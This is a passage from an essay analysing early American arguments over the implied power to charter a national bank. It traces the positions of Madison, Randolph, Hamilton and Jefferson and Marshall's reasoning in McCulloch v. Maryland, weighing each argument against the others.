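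The bank's supporters also listed things Congress had already done without express authority. It had set up governments in the western territories, and Ames called such a government a kind of corporation, "in its nature the most important". Madison replied that the territories were a special case. Randolph thought so too, because the Constitution separately lets Congress make rules for federal territory. Congress had also taken over the lighthouses, with Madison's support, although building a lighthouse does not regulate trade. That precedent weakens Jefferson's position more than Madison's, because Madison could have called a lighthouse a modest and direct aid to shipping.

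The removal of officials was the precedent that troubled Madison most. In 1789 he had persuaded the House that the president could dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent, though the Constitution does not mention such a power. Sedgwick and Gerry reminded him of it. Gerry said that if Congress could infer this power for the president, it could infer others and make him a despot. Madison told the House that the cases were different, but as Reinstein notes, the record leaves out his explanation.

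Madison's support for the president's removal power may be consistent with his opposition to the national bank, because the Constitution grants executive and legislative power differently. Article II gives the president "the executive Power" as a whole, while Article I gives Congress only the legislative powers "herein granted". If removal is part of executive power, the president already has it under the general grant, and it doesn't need to be inferred from a list. People still disagree about whether Article II gives the president that much power.

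Ames also argued that Congress could charter a bank in the future capital, because it would have complete authority over that district of ten miles square, and that the dispute was therefore "a question of place, and not of principle". James Jackson of Georgia answered that Congress could not force such a bank's notes to circulate outside the district. A more basic reply is that Congress has a general power to make laws inside the district that it lacks in the states, so its ability to create corporations there does not show that the enumerated powers allow it to create them elsewhere.

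### When Madison raised the objection

Some of these members thought Madison did not believe his own argument. The law professor Richard Primus, in *The Essential Characteristic* (2018), is more sympathetic but agrees that Madison found the argument late. Hamilton's report reached Congress in the middle of December 1790. Over the next seven weeks, Madison and others discussed debt, paper money and monopoly in their letters and notes about the bank, but Primus found nobody who said that the bank exceeded the enumerated powers until near the end. The earliest sign that Madison was considering the objection is in a letter of 30 January 1791, three days before his speech.

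Primus also argues that Madison had not previously cared much about limiting Congress by listing its powers. In 1785 Madison wrote to Caleb Wallace, a college friend, that listing a legislature's powers was not a good way to limit it. In 1787 he wanted Congress to be able to charter corporations.

Primus distinguishes internal limits, which come from the terms of the grant itself, from external limits, which are separate prohibitions such as those in the First Amendment. Several states that disliked chartered monopolies had asked for an external limit, an amendment forbidding Congress to create them. Madison left it out of the amendments he proposed in 1789, and Congress voted it down when others proposed it. So by 1791 Madison had serious objections to the bank but no clear prohibition to cite. Primus suggests that he recast his objections as a claim about what the list of powers left out.

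Primus calls his case inferential. He thinks those who dismissed the argument as a ruse were probably too harsh, and says that an argument can be late and still be right. Madison told the House that he had held his opinion since the date of the Constitution. One would expect him to say so, but his proposals at the Convention give the claim some support, because he had less reason to ask for a power he thought Congress already had. That support is limited, because he had also asked for an express power to establish offices when other delegates thought the clause covered it.

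The timetable also partly explains the silence. The bill began in the Senate on 3 January and passed there on 20 January. Because the Senate met in secret, there is no reliable record of what its members said about the Constitution. Madison, who sat in the House, gave his speech thirteen days after the Senate's vote, which does not seem especially slow for a long constitutional argument. But the timetable does not explain why he and others wrote so much about the bank in December and January without mentioning the constitutional problem.

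The lack of early constitutional objections to the bank weakens Madison's claims about ratification more than it casts doubt on his sincerity. If the people who ratified the Constitution had clearly understood that Congress could not charter a bank, somebody would probably have objected on that ground soon after Hamilton proposed one. The states' proposed amendments against monopolies also weaken Madison's claims, because states that were sure Congress lacked the power would have had little need to forbid its use, except as a precaution. Madison was probably right that supporters had promised a government of limited powers, but it is much less clear that their listeners took the promise to rule out a bank.

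The two scholars also disagree about the vote of 39 to 20. Reinstein sees it as the First Congress soundly rejecting Madison's limits on implied powers. Primus thinks the majority was probably a coalition of members who believed that the enumerated powers covered the bank, members who believed that Congress did not need an enumerated power, and perhaps some who had no clear view of the constitutional question. Primus is more convincing here, because a member who thought like Ames would have voted for the bank whether or not Madison's fifth rule was a good one.

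### Randolph's two papers

Randolph gave Washington two papers on 12 February, and Reinstein quotes from both. The first concluded that the bill was unconstitutional. Randolph recommended reading a constitution with "discreet liberality", more generously than a statute, because it only summarises matters that later laws will fill in. But he wanted more caution with the federal Constitution than with those of the states, because he thought mistakes were easier to make in defining partial powers than general ones.

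Randolph treated "necessary" as meaning incidental, so that the clause covered the natural means of carrying out a power. Each named power, he wrote, includes "those details which properly constitute the whole of the subject". He therefore tried to list the details of the powers to tax, borrow and regulate commerce, and none of his lists included creating a bank. For commerce among the states, he listed little more than setting the forms of trade between them and enforcing the Constitution's own prohibitions, such as the one on favouring one state's ports over another's.

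Randolph's approach has an advantage over Jefferson's because he could ask what a power consists of without first deciding how badly the government needed a particular means. But the result depends on how well someone lists the parts of each power. The lighthouses that Congress already maintained for coastal shipping do not obviously belong on Randolph's list for trade among the states, and Hamilton soon criticised him for leaving out important parts of all three powers. Randolph said that reasoning must settle the details, but that gives little guidance when two people reason their way to different lists.

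Randolph's second paper corrected what he saw as bad arguments in the debate, including some on his own side. He rejected the appeal to the Convention's vote on corporations and asked what might happen if "an almost unknown history" controlled the meaning of the text. He knew that history better than most because he had seconded Madison's motion on that occasion.

Randolph also rejected Madison's argument from the list of powers, which depended on the Constitution's arrangement being "logically exact". If the power to raise armies is only incidental to the power to declare war, he reasoned, naming it cannot exclude all other incidental powers, or Congress would sink to "the feebleness of the old one", which had only the powers expressly delegated to it. If raising armies is instead an independent power, which Congress can use apart from war, such as to keep an army in peacetime, the drafters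 had to name it in order to grant it in full. Either way, the mention of armies is not evidence against a power to charter a bank.

Randolph's reply defeats the argument from the list, but Madison's fifth rule also rests on the ordinary expectation that people who delegate authority will mention the major powers. Randolph's reply suggests judging an implied power instead by whether Congress could use it independently of the named one. By that measure the bank is a mixed case. Holding tax money and lending to the Treasury served the government's finances, but the bank would also lend to merchants for its own profit.

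### "Ordinary" means and a new institution

The bank's supporters used a standard similar to Madison's technical means and Randolph's natural ones. Sedgwick had defended "known and usual means", and Elias Boudinot used almost the same words. The two sides reached opposite results partly because a national bank was ordinary in Europe but new in America. The Bank of England had operated for almost a century, while the United States had little experience with even small banks.

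The one American precedent was the Bank of North America, which Congress had chartered under the Articles of Confederation. But Madison called it "the child of necessity" and said Congress's regular powers under the Articles could never justify it. He pointed out that Congress had shown its own doubts by asking the states to charter the bank as well.

Whether chartering the bank was an ordinary means also depends largely on how one describes it. Governments had created corporations for centuries and had borrowed from lenders for even longer, but no American government had created a private company of this size with these privileges. The test of ordinary means provides no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

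If "ordinary" means customary, the test also works badly for anything new. Congress could not start sending the mail by rail, for example, until other governments or private firms had made the practice normal. A defender of the test could reply that carrying the mail is the ordinary means and the train is only a new tool. But the bank's supporters could similarly argue that borrowing is ordinary and the bank is only a new way of organising the lenders.

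Madison's rule about importance distinguishes carrying mail by train from chartering the bank. Putting mailbags on a train does not create a legal person, displace state property law or give anyone an exclusive privilege. If Congress instead chartered a railway company and gave it a monopoly, Madison could object just as he did to the bank, regardless of how new trains were. For new institutions, the importance of a power therefore matters more than its naturalness.

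A power can also become more natural over time without becoming minor. When Madison signed the second bank's charter in 1816, the country had had twenty years' experience of a national bank, and a bank was no longer an unusual means. But the power to create one was as important as it had been in 1791.

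## Hamilton's view that any fitting means to a lawful end is allowed

In his opinion to Washington of 23 February 1791, Alexander Hamilton argued that the government may use any means that plainly relates to a purpose within its listed powers, unless the Constitution forbids it. Jefferson had asked how badly the government needed the bank, and Madison how important a power it would take to create it, but under Hamilton's rule, the natural relation test, neither question decides whether a means is constitutional. Hamilton derived the rule from a general theory of government, which he thought was enough to settle the case, but he also answered his colleagues' objections and traced the bank's connection to particular powers. Marshall later drew heavily on Hamilton's opinion in *McCulloch*.

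### From sovereign powers to a charter

The argument in Hamilton's *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bank* runs as follows:

1. Every power that a government holds is sovereign, meaning that the government has full authority over the matters the power covers.
2. A sovereign power includes the right to use all means "requisite, and fairly applicable" to its ends.
3. A corporation is a means to an end and never an end in itself.
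4. Congress may therefore create a corporation for a purpose within its listed powers.

Hamilton had to explain how the federal government could be sovereign when Americans had divided sovereignty between the nation and the states. He answered that each government was sovereign over its own matters and had no authority over the other's. The Constitution forbids the states to coin money and make treaties, among other things, yet nobody concluded that the states had no sovereign power. If limits destroyed sovereignty, he wrote, Americans would be "a people governed without government". He also cited the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal laws passed in pursuance of the Constitution the supreme law of the land. He argued that a power that can make supreme law on a matter must be sovereign on that matter.

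To show that a corporation is only a means, Hamilton described merchants who pool their capital to carry on a trade. The trade is their end, and pooling the capital is their main way of pursuing it. A charter merely gives the group a legal capacity that makes the business safer and more convenient. He added that Roman law had let private associations form corporations for any purpose, and that in England the executive often delegated the power to create them. He therefore thought Madison had exaggerated the importance of incorporation. Hamilton was right that nobody wants a corporation for its own sake, but that doesn't show that a charter is a minor means. Nobody wants an army for its own sake either, and the Constitution still lists the power to raise one separately.

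Hamilton illustrated the conclusion with two imaginary corporations. Congress could not create one to manage Philadelphia's police, a word that then covered the general good order of a town, because it had no authority over the city's police. It could create one to help collect federal taxes because it had the authority to collect them. The two companies might have identical charters and differ only in their purpose. Hamilton therefore thought that whether Congress could create a corporation depended on what the corporation was for, and that Jefferson and Randolph were wrong to say it never could.

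### Replies to Jefferson on "necessary"

Jefferson had argued that a means is necessary only if the listed power would be worthless without it. Hamilton replied that in ordinary speech "necessary" often means "no more than needful, requisite, incidental, useful, or conducive to". People say it is necessary for a government to do something when they mean only that doing it would serve the government's interests. He thought Jefferson read the clause as if "absolutely" or "indispensably" came before "necessary".

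Hamilton's list of synonyms is a good reply to anyone who thinks "necessary" can only mean "indispensable". But the synonyms range from "requisite", which is close to indispensable, to "conducive", which means merely helpful. That people often used the word loosely does not show that the drafters did so here. The study of founding-era usage by Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson suggests a meaning somewhere between Jefferson's and Hamilton's.

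Hamilton also argued that Jefferson's test would be unworkable because officials could hardly ever be certain that a measure was indispensable. Officials plead extreme necessity to excuse exceeding their authority in an emergency, and he complained that Jefferson's test would make that excuse the rule for everyday government.

Hamilton then applied Jefferson's reasoning to the states. No state constitution expressly gave a power to create corporations, and every government, he said, may pass only the laws that are necessary and proper for its purposes. A state can do its public business without a bank, and a town can manage without a charter, so by Jefferson's logic no state could charter a bank or a town. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the state legislatures had general authority to make laws and did not need to find each power in a list. The comparison works only if Congress's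 powers resemble theirs, which the two sides disputed.

Jefferson had also pointed out that existing state banks could do much of the work. Hamilton answered that these banks might disappear tomorrow, and that a constitutional right must be "the same to day as to morrow". He thought changing circumstances could affect whether a bank was wise, but not whether it was constitutional.

Hamilton went too far in arguing that the constitutional right to use a power cannot depend on circumstances, because a fixed rule can give different answers as the facts change. The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention in court, only during a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it. Whether the government may suspend it therefore depends on circumstances, and Jefferson's test of necessity could work in the same way. A better objection to Jefferson's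 test is that it would be impractical. If a national bank were lawful only while state banks were inadequate, a twenty-year charter could become invalid when a state opened a good bank and valid again when that bank failed.

Hamilton's general answer was that the degree to which a measure is necessary "can never be a test of the legal right ...". He considered that degree a matter of opinion, and so a question of whether the measure is wise. Reinstein defends this view by pointing out that Congress could have set up a public bank, chartered a private one or relied on the state banks. Hamilton's side feared that investors would not trust a public bank, while Madison's side saw a private one as a windfall for the rich. Reinstein argues that no lawsuit could settle such a dispute, so courts should ordinarily leave the degree of necessity to Congress.

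That is a persuasive reason for judges not to decide the matter, but Hamilton was advising a president, who routinely makes political judgments. It also allows that the Constitution may set a standard of necessity that members of Congress must apply themselves. Hamilton went further and denied that the degree of necessity affected Congress's authority.

### The lighthouse act

Hamilton's best evidence against Jefferson came from Congress's own practice. On 7 August 1789 it had passed an act that, according to Reinstein, provided for a lighthouse on Chesapeake Bay. The act also made the federal government responsible for the lighthouses, beacons, buoys and public piers that the states handed over. Hamilton thought only the power to regulate trade could authorize this law. Yet that power would still have had some use without federal lighthouses, so the act would fail Jefferson's test.

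The history supports Hamilton, because federal lighthouses were sensible but not indispensable. The states had owned and maintained the lighthouses until then, and had paid for them with taxes on the tonnage of ships. Although the Constitution now forbade those taxes without Congress's consent, Congress did not have to take over the cost. It could have consented to the state taxes, but it chose to impose a federal tonnage tax instead.

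A defender of Jefferson could reply that the act was itself a mistake. According to Kaczorowski (2016), in *Inherent National Sovereignty Constitutionalism*, William Giles had made a similar argument about precedents in the House, saying that Congress should stop its unconstitutional acts rather than use them to justify more. That position is consistent, but it would mean giving up a useful law that few people thought dangerous. Madison himself had supported the tonnage tax partly because it would pay for lighthouses.

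The act raises a problem for Hamilton too. Reinstein quotes the legal historian David Currie, who observed that building and running lighthouses is not itself a regulation of commerce and not obviously necessary or proper for regulating it. Reinstein argues that Congress taxes ships to pay for lighthouses, that the lighthouses help foreign and coastal trade, and that helping trade is a proper way of regulating it. The last step is doubtful because helping merchants is different from making rules for them. If the act was valid, it is strong evidence against Jefferson's test but much weaker evidence for Hamilton's, since Madison's narrower rule could allow it too.

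### The limits Hamilton kept

Hamilton denied that his doctrine would give Congress power over everything. In his main statement of the test, he set three conditions for a measure:

- Its end must be "clearly comprehended" within a listed power.
- It must have an "obvious relation" to that end.
- No particular provision of the Constitution may forbid it.

Earlier in the opinion, Hamilton had also excluded means that are immoral or contrary to "the essential ends of political society". He left these two limits out of the later statement, perhaps because he thought they applied to every government. He did not say who would enforce them.

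Hamilton acknowledged that some measures would be clearly within federal power, some clearly outside it, and others open to reasonable disagreement. He wanted to allow "a reasonable latitude of judgment" in the disputed cases. This does not fit easily with his demand for an obvious relation between a measure and its end, since a relation that reasonable people dispute is not very obvious.

Hamilton also asked whether a measure abridges an existing right of a state or an individual. If it does not, there is a strong presumption that it is constitutional, and a slighter connection to a listed purpose may be enough. A measure that does abridge a right lacks this advantage but may still be valid. Congress could ban certain exports, for example, even though the common law of every state let people send their property abroad. Jefferson, who opposed the bank, had come close to the same idea when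 he argued that overriding state property law required a stronger necessity.

Hamilton thought the bank easily passed this test, because states could still charter banks and individuals could still go into banking. In *Final Version of an Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act* (Founders Online), he also used this point against Jefferson's charge of monopoly. He said a monopoly legally prevents others from carrying on a trade, while the bill only promised that Congress would not give another company the same privileges. The bank's by-laws could not override state law either, because they would bind only its members and had to comply with both state and federal law.

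Hamilton's answer about state rules on inheritance and on landholding by foreigners is less convincing. He wrote that a corporation has no heirs and no country, so such rules do not apply to it. That may be correct as a legal classification, but foreigners who could not own land directly could still have held it through the bank.

Hamilton's better reply was that nearly every new law changes an old one, so a change to state law cannot by itself make a federal act unconstitutional. He gave the example of bankruptcy, where a uniform federal law would displace some states' existing laws. But the Constitution lists the power to pass bankruptcy laws, so the example does not show that Congress can displace state law just as freely when it uses means the Constitution does not list.

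Hamilton kept two other limits. Congress could not spend money on a purely local purpose, though it had wide discretion over what would benefit the whole country. He also suggested asking whether an institution had more to do with the business of the states or of the federal government. He admitted that this was a less precise guide, but thought the bank's use in national defence decided the matter.

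### Resulting powers

Besides express and implied powers, Hamilton described a third class that he called "resulting powers". These come from the government's powers as a whole and from the nature of political society, rather than from any one listed power. Hamilton argued, for example, that if the United States conquered a neighbour's territory, it would have full authority to govern the people there, including the authority to create corporations.

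The example seems reasonable, since a government that can fight a war presumably has to be able to govern what it wins. But it may not need a special class of powers, because Congress has an express power to make rules for territory that belongs to the United States, and conquered land could come under that clause. Hamilton used the clause later in the opinion to explain how Congress had set up governments in the west.

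Resulting powers are also hard to reconcile with the rest of Hamilton's doctrine. He relied on the list of enumerated powers to show that Congress's authority had limits, and a power that comes from the list as a whole is much harder to check against any item on it. He did not need resulting powers to defend the bank, and Reinstein notes that he did not rely on them for that purpose. He used the example of conquest to show that a federal power to create corporations could exist without being named, and then returned to the enumerated powers.

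### The bank's links to the listed powers

Primus found that some members of the First Congress doubted that the bank needed a specific listed power at all. Hamilton still named several, claiming that the bank had an immediate relation to collecting taxes and borrowing money, and a more or less direct one to regulating trade between the states and supporting the armed forces.

Hamilton connected the bank to taxes in small steps. A government that collects taxes has to decide what people may pay them in. Congress had chosen gold and silver, but it could have chosen notes of its own. It could then set aside a fund of coin to redeem the notes and put officers in charge of it, which Hamilton argued would already be a simple bank. Next, the officers could take deposits from the public and make loans. Finally, to reassure people that the government would not seize the fund, Congress could vest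 it in the officers and their successors. They would then hold property in succession as a legal body, which was Hamilton's definition of a corporation.

The early steps of Hamilton's argument are strong, because notes that people can use to pay taxes are plainly connected to collecting them. The connection weakens when the officers start lending to the public, which doesn't help collect any tax. Hamilton said only that forbidding such additions would be "to refine away all government". The officers' fund would also be public, whereas private investors were to own four-fifths of the real bank. He thought people would probably not trust notes from a bank wholly under public control. His other argument, that more money in circulation makes taxes easier to pay, is weak, since anything that makes people richer does the same.

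He also gave a practical answer to Jefferson's plan for moving money by treasury orders and bills of exchange. If the Treasury owed more interest in a state than it collected there in taxes, and the state's trade with the capital was balanced, coin would have to travel to that state unless people there accepted the bank's notes instead. The interest was due in thirteen places, and the amounts kept shifting as the debt changed hands. Hamilton, who had to arrange the payments, said that only someone who had done it could appreciate how inconvenient it was.

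The link to borrowing is the strongest. Taxes take time to come in, and a government at war may need money at once. Hamilton's example was an expedition that Congress was preparing against Native Americans on the north-western frontier, which the editors' notes in Founders Online connect to an attack on the settlement of Big Bottom. The money was to come from a tax on spirits that the government would not begin to collect until July, so it had to borrow in the meantime. Hamilton admitted that existing banks could make the loan. His example therefore shows only that the government needed some bank, not this particular one, but that was enough under his test.

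Hamilton also argued that a borrower may offer lenders something besides interest. Britain had given its lenders lottery tickets, and American loan contracts in Holland promised freedom from taxes and from wartime seizure. If a group of lenders asked for a charter in return for a loan, he thought Congress could agree. Taken alone, this argument would let Congress grant lenders any privilege they asked for, including control of a state's schools. Hamilton partly addressed this problem by saying that there was nothing "unfit, or foreign from the nature of the thing" in incorporating people who lend to the government. This implies that the privilege should be related to lending, as a bank charter is.

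Hamilton was right to reject Jefferson's claim that the bill's $2 million loan was really a repayment. The government would keep its shares after borrowing the money, and it would gain if the dividends exceeded the interest on the loan.

The bank's link to trade is weaker. Hamilton wrote that "money is the very hinge on which commerce turns," and the bank would supply money that people could use in every state. Jefferson had compared creating a bank to growing wheat. Hamilton replied that detailed rules for buying and selling were mostly a local matter, and that Congress's task was to make the general arrangements on which the country's trade depended. His reply shows why the bank would be useful to merchants, but Jefferson's point was that supplying something useful to merchants is not the same as regulating them. The lighthouse act supports Hamilton here, since a common currency aids trade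 much as a lit harbour does. But someone who thinks that act already stretched the commerce power has little reason to accept the bank on this ground.

The defence power adds little to Hamilton's argument from the borrowing power, because the bank would help the army mainly by lending the government money to pay for it. The need for defence does make the borrowing argument more urgent.

Hamilton's argument from public property is the least convincing. Congress may make rules for the territory "or other property" of the United States, and it had used this power to set up governments in the west. Hamilton argued that it could also create a corporation to manage public money, since the government would own part of the bank. On that reasoning, Congress could charter almost any company by buying some of its shares. His limit on local spending would exclude some of these companies, but not a national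 one such as a brewery that sold across the country.

He also took an "aggregate view" of the Constitution, which lets Congress tax, borrow, coin money, regulate the value of foreign coins and manage public property. He argued that together these powers show a plan to give Congress whatever it needs to run the national finances, and that other commercial nations commonly used banks for that purpose. This is a fair way to interpret a doubtful clause, and it suits a bank, which served several of these powers at once. But a critic could reply that the drafters covered money in some detail, so they may have left out a bank deliberately.

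### Whether a listed power is sovereign

The weakest part of Hamilton's theory is its starting premise, that a government with a list of powers is fully sovereign within each of them. The Supremacy Clause does not prove this, because it determines which law prevails when federal and state laws conflict, not how far Congress's authority extends. The clause covers only federal laws made "in pursuance" of the Constitution, so it applies only if Congress had authority to pass the law.

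Hamilton also used "sovereign" in two senses, to mean both having final authority over a subject and having every useful means of dealing with it. A government can have that authority without having all those means. Voters could give a water board final authority over a city's water supply, for example, without letting it seize farms to build reservoirs. The Constitution might likewise give Congress final authority over federal borrowing but limit the means Congress may use to borrow.

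Kaczorowski thinks Hamilton shared a wider theory with the bank's supporters in the House. On this theory, Congress has all the powers that sovereign legislatures normally have, but may use them only for the ends the Constitution assigns to it. Kaczorowski argues that a government can therefore have inherent powers and still be limited to delegated ones, because the limit applies to its ends. This makes the theory consistent, but it does not show that the Constitution adopted it, because a grant of power can limit means as well as ends. Madison had told the House that the bank's supporters were reasoning from governments in general and ignoring the "peculiar nature" of one whose powers the Constitution listed.

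Hamilton could have defended the bank without his theory of sovereignty, because the Necessary and Proper Clause gives Congress some choice of means. Most of his replies to Jefferson concern that clause rather than sovereignty. But without the theory, his case would have depended much more on his reading of "necessary", and he could not have assumed that a power includes every useful means of exercising it.

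In 1811, when Congress was debating whether to renew the bank's charter, Peter Porter of New York found another gap in this reasoning. In a speech that Kaczorowski quotes, he accused the bank's supporters of treating "the execution of a power and the attainment of its object" as the same thing. For example, Congress has the power to regulate commerce, and one object of that power is prosperous trade, but a law can make trade prosper without regulating it. The Necessary and Proper Clause covers laws for carrying powers "into Execution", which fits Porter's reading better than a rule allowing anything that promotes a power's object.

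Porter's distinction does not rule out the bank altogether. The Treasury would borrow from it, so Congress could reasonably call it a means of carrying out the power to borrow. The bank is much harder to describe as a means of carrying out the power to regulate commerce, because a merchant who used its notes would be under no new rule about how to trade.

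## Marshall's rule in McCulloch v. Maryland

Chief Justice John Marshall held in 1819 that Congress may use any appropriate means that is plainly adapted to a legitimate end, unless the Constitution prohibits it. Most of his reasons were not new. Schwartz notes in *Misreading McCulloch v. Maryland* (2015) that the historian Charles Hobson found hardly anything in the first part of the opinion that Marshall could not have taken from Hamilton or another earlier speech or argument. But Marshall left out several of Hamilton's broadest claims.

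### The weight of past practice

Marshall began by arguing that the nation's history had already partly answered whether Congress could charter a bank, according to the text of the opinion on Justia. The first Congress had passed a bank bill after a full debate, Washington's cabinet had argued over it again, and a later Congress had chartered a second bank after the country had tried going without one.

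Marshall wrote that people could still resist a "bold and daring usurpation" even after a longer acquiescence than the bank had received. But he thought the government's practice deserved weight here because the question was doubtful and concerned the division of power between governments, not "the great principles of liberty". Congress had also acted deliberately, and investors, relying on its acts, had put a great deal of money into the bank.

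Madison had reached a similar position as president. Marshall's account somewhat oversimplifies the history, though. When Congress refused to renew the first bank's charter in 1811, many of the old constitutional objectors still opposed it, but Marshall treated the refusal only as a mistake from which the country had learned. Still, he did not rest the case on past practice. He said he would have upheld the law even if the question had been new, and most of the opinion tries to show why.

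### The people as the source of the Constitution

Maryland's lawyers argued that sovereign states had made the Constitution, so the federal government had to use its powers in subordination to them. Marshall answered that state legislatures had chosen the delegates to Philadelphia, but what the delegates wrote was "a mere proposal" until the people adopted it in conventions. The people met state by state, but Marshall asked where else they could have met. He did not think this made their decision one of the state governments, which could neither confirm nor veto it.

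Marshall was right that the people ratified the Constitution through conventions, but each convention bound only its own state. North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed outside the new Union until their conventions agreed to join, which gives some support to Maryland's view that the Constitution was an act of sovereign states.

The relevance of this dispute to implied powers is also unclear. Either the people or the states could have granted broad or narrow powers, so knowing who granted them does not settle how far they extend. Marshall may have seen the difficulty, because he added in parentheses "whatever may be the influence of this fact on the case". He relied on the point much more heavily later, when he argued against Maryland's tax.

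### Why a constitution cannot list every means

Marshall accepted that the federal government is "one of enumerated powers" and that the list mentions neither banks nor corporations. But he found that the Constitution, unlike the Articles of Confederation, did not exclude implied powers. Even the Tenth Amendment left out the word "expressly". He concluded that whether Congress had a disputed power depended on "a fair construction of the whole instrument".

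Marshall wrote that a constitution that set out every subdivision of its powers, and every means of using them, would have "the prolixity of a legal code", and the public would probably never understand it. He reasoned that a constitution therefore marks only the "great outlines" and leaves readers to work out the "minor ingredients" from the nature of the things it lists. His best-known remark, that "it is a Constitution we are expounding", comes from this passage.

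Theodore Sedgwick had told the House much the same in 1791. Marshall added evidence from Section 9 of Article I, which forbids Congress to do certain things. He asked why the drafters would have included some of those bans if Congress had only the powers spelled out in the list. He gave no example, but the ban on titles of nobility is a good one, since no listed power comes close to letting Congress grant one.

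Marshall's argument shows that the Constitution must leave some means unlisted, but not which ones. A clause on corporations would have added only one line, and the drafters had included clauses on post offices and counterfeiting. Marshall still had to show that creating a corporation was the kind of means a constitution leaves unlisted.

### Implied powers without the clause

Marshall argued that Congress would have implied powers even without the Necessary and Proper Clause. The Constitution gives the federal government "the sword and the purse", and people who grant such large powers presumably want the government to use them well. He thought they could not have meant to "clog and embarrass" those powers by withholding the most suitable means. The government had to collect and spend money from the St. Croix River, on the border with Canada, to the Gulf of Mexico, and it might need to move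 funds from north to south or the reverse. Marshall would not adopt a reading that made this "difficult, hazardous and expensive" unless the Constitution's words required it.

Maryland admitted that the government could move its money by the usual methods and denied only that Congress could choose a more convenient one if it required creating a corporation. Marshall replied that a government with the right and the duty to do something must be allowed to choose how to do it, and that anyone who claims one method is forbidden has "the burden of establishing that exception".

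Jefferson and Madison had asked the bank's supporters to show that Congress had the power to charter it, but Marshall asked its opponents to show that Congress did not. This change in the burden of proof may matter more than anything he wrote about the word "necessary". It is reasonable if a grant of power normally includes a free choice of means, but the two sides had been arguing about that since 1791. Readers often miss Marshall's caution that great powers do not bring lesser ones with them "merely because they are inferior". A lesser power must also help to carry out a greater one.

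Marshall then argued that there was nothing special about corporations. Maryland had called the creation of a corporation an act of sovereignty. Marshall agreed, but pointed out that every law is an act of sovereignty, so the objection would also defeat laws that nobody questioned. Like Hamilton, he treated the corporation as a means to other ends. He wrote that nobody gives money to a charity for the sake of its charter or builds a city just to incorporate it. The power to create a corporation could therefore be implied from the listed powers "if it be a direct mode of executing them".

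Later in the opinion, Marshall cited Congress's power to make "all needful rules" for federal territory. Everyone accepted that Congress could use this power to set up territorial governments, which are corporate bodies, and he thought "needful" was no broader than "necessary and proper". William Pinkney, one of the bank's lawyers, also repeated Hamilton's argument from public property, but Marshall wisely used only the comparison of wording. That comparison has its own weakness, because Congress is the whole government of a territory and so needs powers there that it may not need in the states.

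### The arguments about "necessary"

Marshall turned to the Necessary and Proper Clause only after all this. Maryland's lawyers had suggested that its purpose was to let Congress make laws at all. He dismissed this quickly, since the Constitution had already created a legislature and described how a bill becomes law. Their main argument was the one Jefferson had made, that "necessary" limits Congress to means without which a listed power would be worthless. Marshall gave several replies, some stronger than others.

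Marshall started with ordinary usage, writing that "necessary" frequently means only that one thing is "convenient, or useful, or essential to another". He added that the word has degrees, because a thing can be necessary, very necessary or indispensably necessary. Hamilton had said nearly the same, and both men's lists of synonyms share a weakness, since they mix strict words with loose ones. Marshall recognised that usage alone could not decide the matter, and said readers must also consider the subject, the context and the intention of the people using the word.

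The comparison with section 10 of Article I is more persuasive. That section forbids a state to tax imports or exports without the consent of Congress, "except what may be absolutely necessary for executing its inspection laws", which states used to check the quality of goods such as flour and tobacco. Hamilton had complained that Jefferson read the Necessary and Proper Clause as if "absolutely" came before "necessary", as it does in section 10. Marshall, who credited the lawyers in the case with the example, thought the drafters must have believed that "absolutely" changed the meaning, since it would add nothing if "necessary" already meant indispensable.

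This is strong evidence against Jefferson's reading, but it shows only that "necessary" means less than "absolutely necessary", not how much less. The middle meaning that Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson found in founding-era usage fits section 10 as well as Marshall's does.

Marshall also relied on the word "proper". He argued that if the drafters had meant "necessary" strictly, it would have been very odd to add a word whose only possible effect was to soften it. This is probably his weakest point, because a second requirement usually makes a rule harder to satisfy. For example, a landlord who agrees to pay for "necessary and proper repairs" has not agreed to pay for proper but unnecessary ones.

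Marshall's longest reply concerned crime, and its best-remembered example is mail theft. The Constitution gives Congress power to establish post offices and post roads. Marshall said that, on a literal reading, Congress has fully used this power once it has established them. Yet everyone had inferred from it a power to carry the mail, and from that a power to punish people who steal it. The Constitution does mention a few federal crimes, including counterfeiting and piracy, so a strict reader could even claim that Congress may not punish any others, but nobody took that view of mail robbery. Marshall asked why "necessary" should allow Congress to punish a thief but not to use gentler means.

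Marshall made the same point about oaths. The Constitution requires officials to swear to support it, and Congress could plainly require other oaths, though the government could function without them. The Virginia judge Spencer Roane, a critic of the decision, thought it ridiculous to treat an oath as a precedent for a bank.

Marshall's example of punishing mail theft works against Jefferson's test only if the test is read literally. A practical reading that allows clerks and collectors would also allow punishing theft. The example does little against Madison, who could have called punishment a minor and direct way of protecting the mail. But Marshall was answering Maryland's lawyers, who had based their case on the meaning of "necessary", and the example makes it hard for them to keep the strict meaning without giving up the criminal law.

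Marshall also noted that the Necessary and Proper Clause comes at the end of section 8, among the powers of Congress, rather than among the limits in section 9, and that its wording adds a power instead of removing one. If the drafters had wanted a limit, he thought, they would have written that "no laws shall be passed but such as are necessary and proper". He added that they had no reason to hide a limit inside a grant of power. They wanted the states to ratify the Constitution, and opponents feared it would make the federal government too strong, so if the drafters had been willing to mislead anyone, they would have disguised its powers rather than its restrictions.

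The placement of the Necessary and Proper Clause among the powers of Congress is weaker evidence than Marshall suggested, because a grant can contain its own limit. Under Section 8, for example, Congress may raise armies but may not fund them for more than two years at a time, and it may grant copyrights only "for limited Times". Giving an agent money for "necessary supplies" likewise both grants a power and limits it. Marshall's argument from placement does refute the narrower claim that the clause takes away means Congress would otherwise have had. He concluded that even if the clause does not enlarge the powers of Congress, it does not reduce them, and that the drafters may have included it simply to remove doubt.

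Finally, Marshall argued that the Constitution was "intended to endure for ages to come", and that its drafters could foresee later emergencies only dimly. If they had fixed the means in advance, or allowed only indispensable ones, Congress could not have learned from experience. This is a good reason for a constitution to leave some choice of means, but it doesn't establish how much. The Constitution can also adapt through amendment, the remedy Madison had proposed in 1791 for important powers that the drafters left out. Amendments are slow, and Marshall was surely right that nobody wants to pass one each time the Treasury needs a better way to move money, but requiring one for a new kind of institution might be more reasonable.

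### The test and its conditions

Marshall put his rule in one sentence. It begins, "Let the end be legitimate, let it be within the scope of the Constitution". It then approves all means that meet certain conditions. He did not define the conditions separately, but the post office shows how they would apply:

- The end must be legitimate and within the Constitution's scope, so Congress must be pursuing something that the Constitution entrusts to the federal government. A postal service qualifies, but a campaign to improve people's handwriting would not.
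- The means must be "appropriate", or suited to the task. This may add little to the next condition.
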